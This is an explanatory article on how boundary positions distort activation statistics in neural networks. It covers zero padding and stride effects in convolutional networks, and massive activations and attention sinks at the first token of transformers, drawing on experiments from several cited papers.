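# Positional and boundary artifacts in activation-level interpretability

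## How activation statistics are collected, and why position matters

Activation-level interpretability is the study of trained neural networks through the numbers they compute internally as they process an input. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, at each position of the input, such as a patch of a photograph or a word in a sentence. Researchers collect these vectors from many positions of many inputs and compute averages, similarities and other statistics from them. Positions at the edge of an input can distort these statistics for reasons unrelated to content.

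In one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of activation vector lengths is 8.0% of the mean when only each prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word) is included, but 140.0% when all tokens are included. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) attributes much of this difference to a few tokens at the start of the prompt. Someone who saw only the larger figure would wrongly conclude that vector length varies widely throughout the layer.

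### Convolutional networks: one vector per patch

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over an image. At each location, the network multiplies each weight in the kernel by the input value beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). For example, a 3×3 kernel of ones laid over an image of ones gives 9. The sums from one kernel form a grid called a feature map. A layer has many kernels and so produces many feature maps, and the values at one location across all the maps form the activation vector for that location. A single image therefore yields a grid of vectors, hundreds of them in some layers.

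A 3×3 kernel fits into a 5×5 image at three places along each side, so the feature map is only 3×3. In general, an input of side i and a kernel of side k give an output of side i − k + 1 if the kernel moves one step at a time. The loss adds up over layers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of ten layers with 5×5 kernels, which reduce a 240×240 image to 200×200, removing 30% of it, all from the border.

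Padding prevents the feature map from shrinking. The network surrounds the input with p extra rows and columns on each side, usually zeros, and the output side becomes i − k + 2p + 1, where i is the input side and k is the kernel side. With k = 3 and p = 1, a 5×5 input keeps its size. However, zero padding can make the feature map of a uniform image uneven. If the image and kernel are all ones, the output is 9 in the interior, 6 at the edges, where the kernel covers three zeros, and 4 at the corners, where it covers five. The edges and corners make up 16 of the 25 positions in this map and 52 of the 196 in a 14×14 map.

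### Transformers: one vector per token

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens and keeps one vector per token at every layer. Position here means a token's place in the sequence, counted from 0. Many models are designed to take a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at position 0, but "first token" means whatever token is there, BOS or not. When software runs texts of unequal length in one batch, it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. These are unrelated to the zeros added around an image, which are also called padding.

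The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes it as a shared channel to which every layer adds its output. A layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. If the attention block adds (0.5, 0.5) and the feed-forward block adds (0, −1) to a token's vector of (1, 0), the next layer receives (1.5, −0.5). Since blocks only add, a large value from an early block stays in the stream until a later block adds its opposite.

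Each block takes a normalized copy of the stream as input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the normalization used in the Llama family of models, which divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its number of entries. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) passes through unchanged, while (1000, 3, −2, 5) becomes roughly (2, 0.006, −0.004, 0.01). Because the huge entry leaves the others close to zero, two tokens that share it become nearly identical inputs to the block. For the same reason, it matters whether activations are collected before or after normalization. Vectors from the stream can differ in length a thousandfold, while their normalized copies all have the same length, apart from a learned rescaling.

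Each block has many attention heads that run in parallel. Each head turns the normalized vector at every position into three shorter vectors called the query, key and value. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns a row of scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the values.

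The causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In a text of three tokens, only the last can attend to all three. The second can attend to the first two, and scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Only the first token never has another token to attend to, so its weight on itself is 1 whatever the score. In many trained models, the first token also acquires a massive activation, an extremely large value in a few entries of the residual stream, and becomes an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning.

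### What researchers compute

The simplest statistics are the mean vector, the length (or norm) of each vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A high average cosine similarity over many pairs is one sign of anisotropy, the tendency of activation vectors to point in similar directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the vectors vary most.

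Other measures use the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of a matrix X whose rows are the vectors. These values measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides each squared singular value by the sum of the squares to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The share p₁ is a second measure of anisotropy. The matrix-based entropy is H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is 0 if one direction has everything and 1 bit if the total is split equally between two directions. Researchers often take low entropy as a sign that a layer has compressed its input.

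Other tools involve training or labelled examples. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from an activation vector. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, often computed as the mean vector over examples of the behaviour minus the mean over counterexamples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector h from a few of them. Barez and colleagues give its standard training objective as the average of ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z holds the strengths of the dictionary entries, D(z) is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the penalty for using many entries. The average is taken over the activations of a large corpus, so the dictionary depends on the mixture of positions in that corpus.

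*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran a million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1 and took the activation vector at one random position in each. It arranged the vectors on a plane with similar ones close together, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and generated a picture of what each average represented. The paper mentions in passing that the sampling avoided the edges "due to boundary effects".

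### The assumption behind pooling

A pooled statistic treats activations from different positions as interchangeable samples. If μₜ is the mean activation vector at position t and wₜ is the share of the sample from that position, the pooled mean is Σ wₜμₜ. This mean can change when the shares change, even if every μₜ stays the same. The first token makes up a tenth of a ten-token text but only a thousandth of a thousand-token text, so short and long texts can give different means for the same layer of the same model.

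Spread behaves similarly. The variance of a pooled quantity is the average variance within positions plus the variance between the positions' means, and the between-position part can be much larger. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Aparin and Gaintseva found a relative spread of vector lengths of 7.2% at the last prompt token and 478.8% over all prompt tokens. Position accounts for much less of the spread in Gemma-2-9B-it, where the figures are 52.7% and 99.6%. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to the different placement of normalization in that model.

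*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that SAE training assumes positions are interchangeable. The objective adds up the same penalty at every position, which in Bayesian terms amounts to a prior that the dictionary strengths at different positions are independent draws from one distribution. Measurements on two language models contradict both the single distribution and the independence. The intrinsic dimension of the activation vectors, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe them, grew steadily along the sequence, while it stayed nearly flat in artificial data with position-independent statistics. The vectors of the preceding 500 tokens also accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the current one, so a thousand vectors from one text contain much less independent information than a thousand from separate texts. Dropping the first token would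 not make the remaining positions interchangeable, because the intrinsic dimension keeps growing along the sequence.

### Position as a confounder

Epidemiologists traditionally defined a confounder as a pre-exposure variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) consider this definition inadequate because adjusting for some variables that meet it introduces bias instead of removing it. They define a confounder as a member of some minimal set of pre-exposure variables that together suffice to remove the confounding.

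Differences in prompt length can confound steering vectors. Suppose a researcher looks for a refusal direction by averaging activations over all tokens of each prompt, and the prompts that the model refuses happen to be shorter. The first token then has a larger share of the average in that group, so the difference between the two group means contains a multiple of the first token's vector, which is unrelated to refusal. Taking every vector from the same position avoids this problem. Aparin and Gaintseva do this by building their steering directions from the last prompt token of 256 pairs of examples.

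Probes are open to the same mistake. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the target property, as word frequency does with part of speech. Position can be such a correlate too. A common safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and compare the accuracies. This can show that a probe is flexible enough to memorize noise, but not that it relies on position, because the second probe cannot use position to predict random labels.

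Activation statistics need a broader definition of a confounder than the textbook one. Here, a confounder is a variable, such as position, that changes a statistic while researchers attribute the change to the content of the inputs or to the layer as a whole. The textbook definition does not cover comparisons between layers, because every layer has the same positions in the same proportions. Layers differ in how far the vectors at one position depart from the rest.

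An error that comes entirely from sampling or input preparation is a measurement artifact. The 140.0% figure for Llama is an artifact if someone quotes it as the spread among ordinary tokens, because the figure for the same model is 8.0% at other positions. Including or omitting the BOS token can also change the result. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that, on the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold", Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models showed massive activations with the BOS token and none without it. All the Gemma models predicted text worse without the token, so measurements that omit it describe the models in an impaired condition.

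A correct statistic that reflects something the model really does can still lead to a wrong description. In the middle layers of LLaMA3 8B, the matrix-based entropy falls to 0.02 bits. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the BOS token, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits. The low value is right for the matrix as a whole, but it mainly reflects the BOS token's enormous vector and is weak evidence that the other tokens' vectors have become less varied. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do, however, regard the middle layers as a stage of compression. Their deletion also alters the model, so it is not quite the same test as leaving one vector out of the sample. On their account, the enormous vector helps the model switch attention heads off, because a head that directs its attention to the BOS token adds almost nothing to the residual stream.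 A researcher who discards the vector can describe the other tokens more accurately but will miss this mechanism.

Finally, position and content can be linked in the world itself. *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky* (2020) documents this for urban street scenes, where road fills most of the lower part of the image, and buildings, vegetation and sky fill the upper part. A vector from the top row of a feature map may be unusual because of the zeros above it or because it represents sky. Dropping the row removes both, so adjusting for position can do harm here. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary position and content independently. Sun and colleagues did this for language models by placing each token in a model's vocabulary at position 0 in turn. In all seven models they tested, more than 98% of the tokens acquired massive activations there, and the same tokens rarely did so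 at later positions.

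## Padding in convolutional networks: derivation and retraining experiments

Researchers can separate the effects of position from those of content in a convolutional network by giving it a blank image. The input is the same everywhere, so any spatial variation in the feature maps comes from the network itself.

### How a zero border enters a feature map

Suppose every pixel of the input is 0, which represents plain grey in many image networks. The first layer pads the image with more zeros, so the border makes no difference. Each kernel computes a weighted sum of 0 at every location and adds its bias, a learned constant. If the bias is 1, the first feature map is a uniform grid of ones.

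The second layer pads this grid with zeros again, but the padding now differs from the ones in the map. Suppose the layer has no bias and a 3×3 kernel with the rows (0, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 0). In the interior, the output is the sum of the kernel's weights, 4. At the left edge, the weight of −1 falls on the padding, so the output rises to 5. At the right edge, the weight of 2 does, so the output drops to 2. Along the top and bottom, the output is 3. The output therefore has a one-pixel rim whose values vary by side because the kernel's outer weights differ.

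If a third layer applies the same kernel, the rim becomes two pixels wide. In a map seven positions across, the middle row develops like this:

| Layer | Values along the middle row |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 |
| 3 | 23, 15, 16, 16, 16, 12, 2 |

The 15 in the last row comes from a window that contains no padding. It differs from 16 only because the window covers the 5 at the edge of the previous map. Each further 3×3 layer spreads the disturbance one position inwards. Each position also corresponds to a larger area of the image as the network reduces its resolution, so after three halvings, one step inwards is eight pixels.

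If the biases in every layer were 0, an all-zero image would produce all-zero feature maps, and the zero padding would have no effect. Padding would still affect the feature maps of a photograph, because most networks apply a ReLU function after each layer, which replaces negative values with 0. The typical value in a feature map is therefore positive, and a border of zeros forms an artificial edge.

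In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) observed this progression in a trained network. They fed a zero image to a traffic light detector and averaged each layer's feature maps over all its filters. The first average map was constant. The second was constant except for a one-pixel rim, lower at the left border and higher at the other three. In later layers the rim thickened into several lines per side, and from about the eighth layer the lines spread towards the interior.

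### A blind spot in a traffic light detector

The investigation began when the detector found a clearly visible traffic light in one frame of a driving sequence but missed it in the next, after only a small vertical shift in the scene. Feature maps averaged over the whole test set contained straight lines that matched nothing in the road scenes, and the same lines appeared in the maps for a zero image.

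To find small objects, the detector uses the 512 feature maps of its eleventh convolutional layer to compute a "traffic light" score and a "background" score at each of 45 × 80 locations. With a zero image, these scores should be the same everywhere, but a horizontal band near the top had higher background scores and lower traffic light scores. When a real traffic light fell inside this band, the detector gave it a score of 7%, far below the threshold for reporting an object. Shifting the scene up or down made the light detectable again.

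To check that the result wasn't specific to one scene, Alsallakh and colleagues also built test images with a single traffic light at a known place and recorded the score for each place. The scores collapsed in the same band. When they replaced the zeros with mirror padding, which fills the border with a reflection of the feature map, the band disappeared from the score map. Retraining the detector with mirror padding raised its average precision, a summary of how many objects it finds and how many of its detections are right. Average precision rose from 49.58% to 57% when a detection had to overlap the true box by at least 50%, and from 3.7% to 8.44% when the required overlap was 75%.

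The retraining figures are reported without any spread over repeated runs, so they alone do not establish how large the benefit is. The evidence that zero padding causes the failure is stronger, because the failure occurs in the same location as a pattern that appears without any image content, and both disappear when the zeros are removed.

### Uneven padding at stride 2

The rim in the detector differed from side to side, which zero padding alone does not explain. Part of the asymmetry comes from the layers that reduce resolution by moving the kernel two steps at a time (stride 2).

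A map six rows high has eight rows after one row of padding is added at the top and bottom. A 3×3 kernel moving two rows at a time covers rows 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. Another step would need a ninth row, so the kernel uses the top padding but never reaches the bottom padding in row 8. A map seven rows high has nine rows after padding, so a fourth step covers rows 7 to 9 and the kernel uses the padding at both borders.

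A kernel of side k and stride s that produces h′ output rows covers s(h′ − 1) + k rows. Padding is applied evenly on both sides if this number equals the padded height h + 2p, where h is the input height and p is the padding on each side. With s = 2, k = 3 and p = 1, this gives h = 2h′ − 1, so h must be odd. The same condition holds for the first layer of ResNets, a widely used family of image classifiers, which has a 7×7 kernel and three rows of padding on each side.

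ResNets have five such layers, and the condition must hold at each. A final height of h₅ therefore requires an input height of 2⁵(h₅ − 1) + 1, which is 32a + 1 for a whole number a. The standard image size for these networks is 224, which is 32 × 7, so it fails the condition. The heights entering the five layers are 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14, all even, so each layer leaves at least part of its bottom and right padding unused. With an image size of 225, the heights are 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15, all odd, so the condition holds at every layer.

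At 224 pixels, the last of these layers turns a 14×14 map into a 7×7 one. The kernel takes seven vertical positions. Its top row covers padding zeros at the first position, and its bottom row never covers any. Padding therefore lowers the average value under the top row by a seventh and doesn't affect the average under the bottom row. The same is true of the kernel's left and right columns, respectively. At 225 pixels there are eight positions, and padding lowers the averages under the top and bottom rows by an eighth each.

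### Kernels that adapt to the padding

During training, the update to each weight is proportional to the input value it multiplies. A weight that multiplies zeros more often than its neighbours learns from different data, so uneven padding should affect the learned kernels. Alsallakh and colleagues tested this by averaging all the 3×3 kernels in each layer of several ResNets. A single kernel may be asymmetric for good reason, since a detector of vertical edges has to treat left and right differently, but such differences might be expected to largely cancel over hundreds of kernels. In the networks trained at 224 pixels, some of the average kernels near the stride-2 layers were clearly asymmetric. Retraining at 225 pixels removed most of the asymmetry.

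The larger images contained no additional information. The researchers added one row and one column of a constant value, on a randomly chosen side. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, nevertheless rose in all five networks they retrained:

| Network | Accuracy at 224 (%) | Accuracy at 225 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19 | 68.80 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93 | 70.27 |
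| ResNet-34 | 73.30 | 73.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65 | 76.01 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37 | 77.67 |

The gains are small and are again reported without a spread over repeated runs. The change also enlarges a ResNet's final feature map from 7×7 to 8×8, which could improve accuracy by itself. For the kernels, two further comparisons rule out image size as the explanation. ResNets trained at 224 pixels with circular padding, which fills each border with values from the opposite side, had highly symmetric average kernels. VGG-16, an older network whose resolution-reducing layers use no padding, also had highly symmetric average kernels, even when trained at 225 pixels, a size that does not halve evenly.

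In a 2021 workshop paper, *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues computed the average kernel and the average 3×3 patch of input values for every 3×3 layer of two ResNet-50 networks. At 224 pixels, the marked asymmetries in the patches appeared at the stride-2 layers and the layers just before them, and the average kernels of the stride-2 layers were skewed in a similar way. At 225 pixels, both the patches and the kernels became symmetric. One kernel was asymmetric at 224 pixels although its average input was not, but it too became symmetric at 225. They concluded that the skew carries no semantic information about the classification task.

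When many kernels in a layer lean towards the same corner, someone interpreting their shapes may mistake an adjustment to an image size chosen for convenience for a learned preference for a certain kind of edge or lighting. A quick check is to estimate the average input patch, which takes only a few hundred images. A stronger test is to retrain the network with even padding and see whether the pattern remains.

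Some patterns have causes other than padding. Many of the weights in the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 form horizontal bands when visualized. Petrov and colleagues had already traced this banding to global average pooling, which averages each final feature map into a single number and so discards location. Alsallakh and colleagues added that the bands resemble the average ImageNet photograph, whose top and bottom differ in brightness. They attribute the banding to the combination of pooling and the data, and their explanation doesn't involve padding. They also warn that asymmetric kernels can reflect real patterns in the data, for example in a network trained on handwritten digits with mostly vertical strokes.

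### Unequal use of input pixels

Padding also determines how often the network uses each pixel. A 3×3 kernel that moves one step at a time covers an interior pixel in nine positions. It covers a corner pixel in four positions with one row of zero padding on each side, and in one position without padding. Alsallakh and colleagues call this uneven coverage foveation, after the small area of the retina where vision is sharpest. With two rows of padding on each side, the kernel covers every pixel nine times, but the map grows with every layer.

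The inequality grows with depth. With ordinary zero padding, a corner pixel has 44% as many paths to the output as an interior pixel after one layer, 31% after two and 23% after three. Alsallakh and colleagues mapped this inequality in whole networks by setting all weights to 1 and counting the paths from each pixel. The affected margin was about twice as wide in ResNet-101 as in ResNet-50, which has half as many layers with kernels larger than 1×1. In ResNet-50, the map was symmetric for 257-pixel images, but at 256 pixels the uneven padding left the bottom and right sides with fewer paths.

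Other kinds of padding change how often each pixel is used. Circular padding uses all pixels equally, and so does mirror padding that repeats the edge pixel. Mirror padding that starts from the next pixel inwards, usually called reflect padding, uses the edge less and a ring just inside it more. Zero padding remains the default partly because it is fast. According to Alsallakh and colleagues, it cuts training and inference time by up to 50%.

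### Reading position out of a frozen network

The padded border gives a convolutional network some information about where things are in an image, even though each kernel applies the same weights everywhere. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) examined how much of this information reaches the deeper layers. They froze the weights of networks trained on ImageNet, resized the feature maps from five depths to a common grid, stacked them, and trained a single unpadded 3×3 layer to predict a fixed picture from them. In one version, the picture was a horizontal gradient from dark to bright. The target was the same for every photograph, so the content of the photographs could not help predict it.

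They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted values have the right order and 0 if they are unrelated to the target. On photographs the network had not seen, the readout layer reached 0.933 with ResNet-152 and 0.742 with VGG-16. Trained directly on the pixels, it reached 0.012. With ResNet-152 it scored even higher on blank images, 0.987 on black and 0.994 on white, so the signal does not come from image content. Position was also easier to recover from deeper layers. In VGG-16 the score rose from 0.101 with the shallowest maps to 0.657 with the deepest, as expected if the disturbance starts at the border and moves inwards.

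Removing all padding from VGG-16 lowered the score from 0.742 to 0.381. Adding one ring of zeros to the readout layer that worked directly on pixels raised its score from 0.012 to 0.274, and adding two rings raised it to 0.397. Islam and colleagues also trained VGG-16 from scratch for segmentation (labelling every pixel), where removing padding lowered accuracy from 23.1% to 12.3%. They took this as evidence that the network relies on position.

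Murase, Suganuma and Okatani (2020), in *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?*, objected that removing the padding greatly shrinks the feature maps as well as hiding the border. The last feature map of VGG-16 goes from 7×7 to a single position, and a network with so little resolution would do badly at segmentation however much position information it encoded. The objection also makes the drop from 0.742 to 0.381 weaker as evidence, since a map with one position has the same value everywhere and cannot help predict a gradient.

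A later experiment by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (*Position, Padding and Predictions*, 2021) avoids this problem. They trained a small five-layer network separately with each kind of padding, then read position from its last layer. All the padded versions keep maps of the same size. The table lists their scores for the horizontal gradient and a bright spot in the centre, beside the pixel counts from Alsallakh and colleagues.

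| Padding | What lies beyond the edge | Use of edge pixels | Score, gradient | Score, central spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Less than interior | 0.406 | 0.591 |
| Circular | Values from the opposite side | Equal | 0.296 | 0.455 |
| Replicate | Copies of the edge pixel | Equal at a width of one pixel, more at larger widths | 0.218 | 0.396 |
| Reflect | Mirror image without the edge pixel | Less than interior | 0.212 | 0.409 |
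| None | Nothing | Much less than interior | 0.204 | 0.429 |

Of these padding types, zero padding gives the strongest signal. Islam and colleagues suggest that circular padding comes second because values from opposite sides of a photograph rarely match, which leaves a visible seam. The bottom row contradicts the paper's summary that a lack of padding prevents position encoding. The score without padding is 0.429, which is well above zero and slightly above the scores for replicate and reflect padding.

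### Position without a visible rim

Networks can also exploit position because a filter's response to a pattern near the border can fall outside the feature map. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) trained a network with a single 5×5 kernel to classify images by whether the same patch appeared in the top-left or bottom-right corner. The network kept only the maximum of its feature map, which should erase location, but it still classified every image correctly.

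A smaller example shows how this is possible. A 3×3 kernel whose only nonzero weight is a 1 in the bottom-right cell shifts the image one pixel up and to the left. A single bright pixel in the top-left corner therefore leaves the map, making the output's maximum 0, while one in the bottom-right corner moves inwards, making the maximum 1.

To find how far from the border such effects reach, Kayhan and van Gemert put small photographs in opposite corners of a black square and surrounded it with increasingly wide black frames. A ResNet-18 could still tell the corners apart with a 128-pixel frame, which is wider than the distance from the border to any pixel in a standard 224-pixel image (at most 112 pixels). Networks trained from scratch on this task worked with the widest frames. Frozen networks trained on ImageNet worked with wider frames than networks with random weights did, so ordinary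 training strengthens the effect.

They also tested whether a network uses position when the task does not require it. Each image showed a red block and a green block, and the class depended on which was on the left. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top for one class and near the bottom for the other. With zero padding, accuracy was 99.8% on test images arranged the same way and 8.4% when the heights were swapped, so the network had learned to classify by height instead of left-right order. Without padding, accuracy was 100.0% and 0.2%. Circular padding gave 73.7% on both tests. Full convolution, which adds enough zeros for every kernel weight to meet every pixel, gave 89.7% on both.

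These results seem to conflict with the readout experiments because the two methods measure different things. Full convolution removed the network's dependence on position here, while the extra ring of zeros made position easier to read for Islam and colleagues. Unpadded networks showed the strongest dependence on height here, yet gave one of the weakest position signals in the table above. Kayhan and van Gemert tested the final decision, after the network had discarded location, and full convolution ensures that no response is lost before then. The readout layer uses the activations at each position separately, and positions near the edge of a fully convolved map still mix image values with zeros. A network can therefore classify shifted images consistently and still have unusual activation vectors along its borders. Removing the padding also creates a boundary effect, through the missing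 kernel positions, so it is not a neutral control.

Alsallakh and colleagues point out that the image sizes in these studies also cause uneven padding, which could partly explain why networks encode position. It cannot be the full explanation, because Kayhan and van Gemert's one-layer network encodes position without a stride-2 layer. No one has yet repeated the readout at an image size such as 225 to measure how much uneven padding contributes.

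### Filters that respond to the border

The readout shows that position is available somewhere in the feature maps. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, looked for the individual filters that carry it. For each filter in three trained classifiers, they collected activations separately from the top row, bottom row, left column, right column and centre of the feature map. They measured how much each border distribution differed from the central one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

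Ordinary edge detectors complicate this test because they respond to the edge between image and padding as they would to any other edge, while most central positions contain no edge. The researchers therefore also compared the border values with only the most extreme central values. They counted a filter as a padding detector if both differences exceeded 0.5. In total, 81 filters in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet met this criterion, between 1.7% and 2.7% of those tested. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises the ResNet-50 count to 193. In the filters the researchers examined closely, replacing the zeros with reflect padding made the border activations indistinguishable from central ones.

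One filter responded most distinctively in the second row from the top, where its 3×3 kernel cannot reach the padding. It must receive the border signal from an earlier layer, and it also stopped responding under reflect padding. A feature map can therefore have an artifact even when its outermost ring looks normal.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested whether these filters affect the output by switching only the 81 in ResNet-50 to reflect padding, without retraining. The total probability that the network assigned to "drum" across the test set fell by 9%, and the total for "cheetah" rose by 10%. Switching an equal number of other filters had very little effect on most classes, but this control is weaker than it looks because the researchers drew it from filters that do not react strongly to padding. The predicted class changed in only 67 of the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most.

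Statistics over many activations can be much more sensitive than decisions. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) studlies a network that predicts the activity of neurons in the mouse visual system from video. The researchers sampled 2,000 units per layer, each a single position in one feature map, and arranged them so that units with similar responses lay close together. In the convolutional layers, some units formed a separate arm. They were strongly active throughout every video and showed no preference for any pattern or direction of movement. The paper presents them as a significant departure from biology because the mouse retina has no such cells.

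In an appendix, Bertram and colleagues trace this arm to padding. The arm disappeared when they sampled only central positions, though they kept the units in their main analysis. The difference from the retina is real in the sense that the network contains these units, but it is poor evidence about how the network processes video because it depends on including positions near the border.

### Defect or useful signal

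Researchers disagree about whether networks should have access to the border. Kayhan and van Gemert regard it mainly as a source of false correlations. With only 50 training images per class, full convolution raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 26.4% to 31.1%, and the advantage shrank as the training set grew. This is consistent with the idea that a network trained on few examples mistakes accidental positions for meaningful ones. Kayhan and van Gemert accept, however, that a network should use position where it truly distinguishes the classes.

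Recent work in physics has found zero padding harmful for a more direct reason, which is that the physical world continues past the edge of the simulated region. *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025) reports that zero and replicate padding caused errors along the boundary, which grew into artificial "bubbles" of hot material and destabilized the simulation. Separate learned filters for edges and corners worked better. *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026) built a network that respects the symmetries of the problem, then reversed its design choices one at a time, and found that restoring zero padding reduced accuracy the most.

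Theory also supports the view that zero padding provides useful information in convolutional diffusion models. These models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and each pixel's update depends on the patch around it. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) points out that a noisy pixel has zero probability of being exactly 0. A patch with a row of exact zeros must therefore lie at the border, so the best possible denoiser compares it only with training patches from matching locations.

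The practical benefit of zero padding depends on what it is compared with. When Islam and colleagues trained a segmentation network on street scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 74.0% with zero padding, 73.9% with reflect padding and 69.1% without padding. Most of the apparent benefit thus comes from having some padding, whatever its values. In the outermost 5% of the image, zero padding did better than reflect padding by 0.7 points. Reflect padding did better for recognizing textures, which look much the same anywhere in an image. On one texture dataset, a ResNet-50 reached 85.0% with reflect padding and 81.7% with zero padding.

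Networks can also partly compensate for poor padding. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compared ways of filling the border in a network that sharpens images. Zeros were by far the worst estimate of the missing values, but after training, the error near the edge was about the same for every method. Overall error was slightly higher with zeros, which the paper takes as evidence that compensating for them uses some of the network's capacity. It also suggests that zeros may be better for less regular data because they mark the edge clearly.

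Murase and colleagues chose the task of outlining organs in chest X-rays and heart scans, where position should matter because the same organ appears in nearly the same place every time. On clean images, zero and reflect padding performed equally well. On X-rays with added noise, the network with zero padding performed better, apparently because it could use information about where lungs usually are. Adding explicit coordinates as inputs removed this difference, but it also made the network worse on images shifted sideways. Whether the border signal helps therefore depends on whether new images are framed like the training images.

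## How the first token of a transformer acquires an extreme vector

The causal mask in a transformer lets the first token attend only to itself. This restriction starts the boundary artifact, as zero padding around the image does in a convolutional network. Sun and colleagues traced how the restriction leads to a massive activation in Llama and Qwen models, largely by examining the trained weights.

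### A fixed linear map

Since the first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, each head outputs that token's own value vector at position 0. The whole attention block then computes

a = Σᵢ OᵢVᵢh

where h is the first token's normalized vector, Vᵢ is the matrix that head i uses to turn h into a value vector, and Oᵢ is the matrix that maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. The sum runs over all heads. Adding up the products OᵢVᵢ gives a single matrix, which is the same for every prompt. At later positions the attention weights vary with the text, so no single matrix describes what the block does.

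Because this operation never changes, training can make use of it. Sun and colleagues found that it moves first-token vectors towards a particular direction, to which a feed-forward block responds extremely strongly. This happens for nearly every token in the vocabulary. The exceptions are mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) have stayed close to their starting values. Periods and line breaks later in a text can acquire extreme vectors in the same way, because early attention heads at those tokens put most of their weight on the token itself.

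### One direction, squared

The feed-forward block in these models computes

y = W(SiLU(Gh) ⊙ Uh)

Here h is the token's normalized vector at the input to this block. The matrices G and U each turn it into a longer list of numbers, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and W combines the products into the output y. SiLU is a smooth function that returns nearly 0 for very negative numbers and nearly the number itself for large positive ones. For tokens with massive activations, SiLU leaves the numbers almost unchanged. Without it, each output entry is a sum of products of two linear functions of h:

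yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Wₖᵢ(gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h)

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the i-th rows of G and U. For most entries k, this sum depends on many directions of h. For the few entries that become massive, one direction dominates and the formula shrinks to

yₖ ≈ λₖ(s·h)²

The unit vector s is the trigger direction, s·h is the component of h along it, and λₖ is the gain for entry k. The gain λₖ and the direction s are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector of the symmetric matrix that represents the sum.

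Squaring s·h makes the block very selective about the direction of h. Normalization gives every h the same length, about 64 in a model with 4,096 entries per vector, so only its direction matters. If the cosine between h and s is 0.05, then s·h is 3.2 and its square is about 10. If the cosine is 0.5, s·h is 32 and its square is 1,024. A cosine ten times larger gives a square a hundred times larger, which the gain then multiplies.

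Sun and colleagues also found that the massive entries share nearly the same trigger direction. The entries therefore grow together, in fixed ratios set by the gains λₖ. This explains why the extreme vectors of different first tokens are so similar.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced one such amplifier in Llama-2-7B to a single hidden unit, number 7890 in the second layer. Its input weights are unusually large and align with the first token's vector but hardly with later tokens' vectors. Most of its output weights are near zero, but a few large ones send the signal into vector entries such as number 2533. When the next layer normalizes the first token's vector, that entry is still about 260 times the average entry's size.

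The learned rescaling in normalization can also contribute. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that, in Qwen3-4B, the rescaling just before the amplifying block enlarges the first token's vector much more than other tokens' vectors. They still identify the feed-forward block as the main cause.

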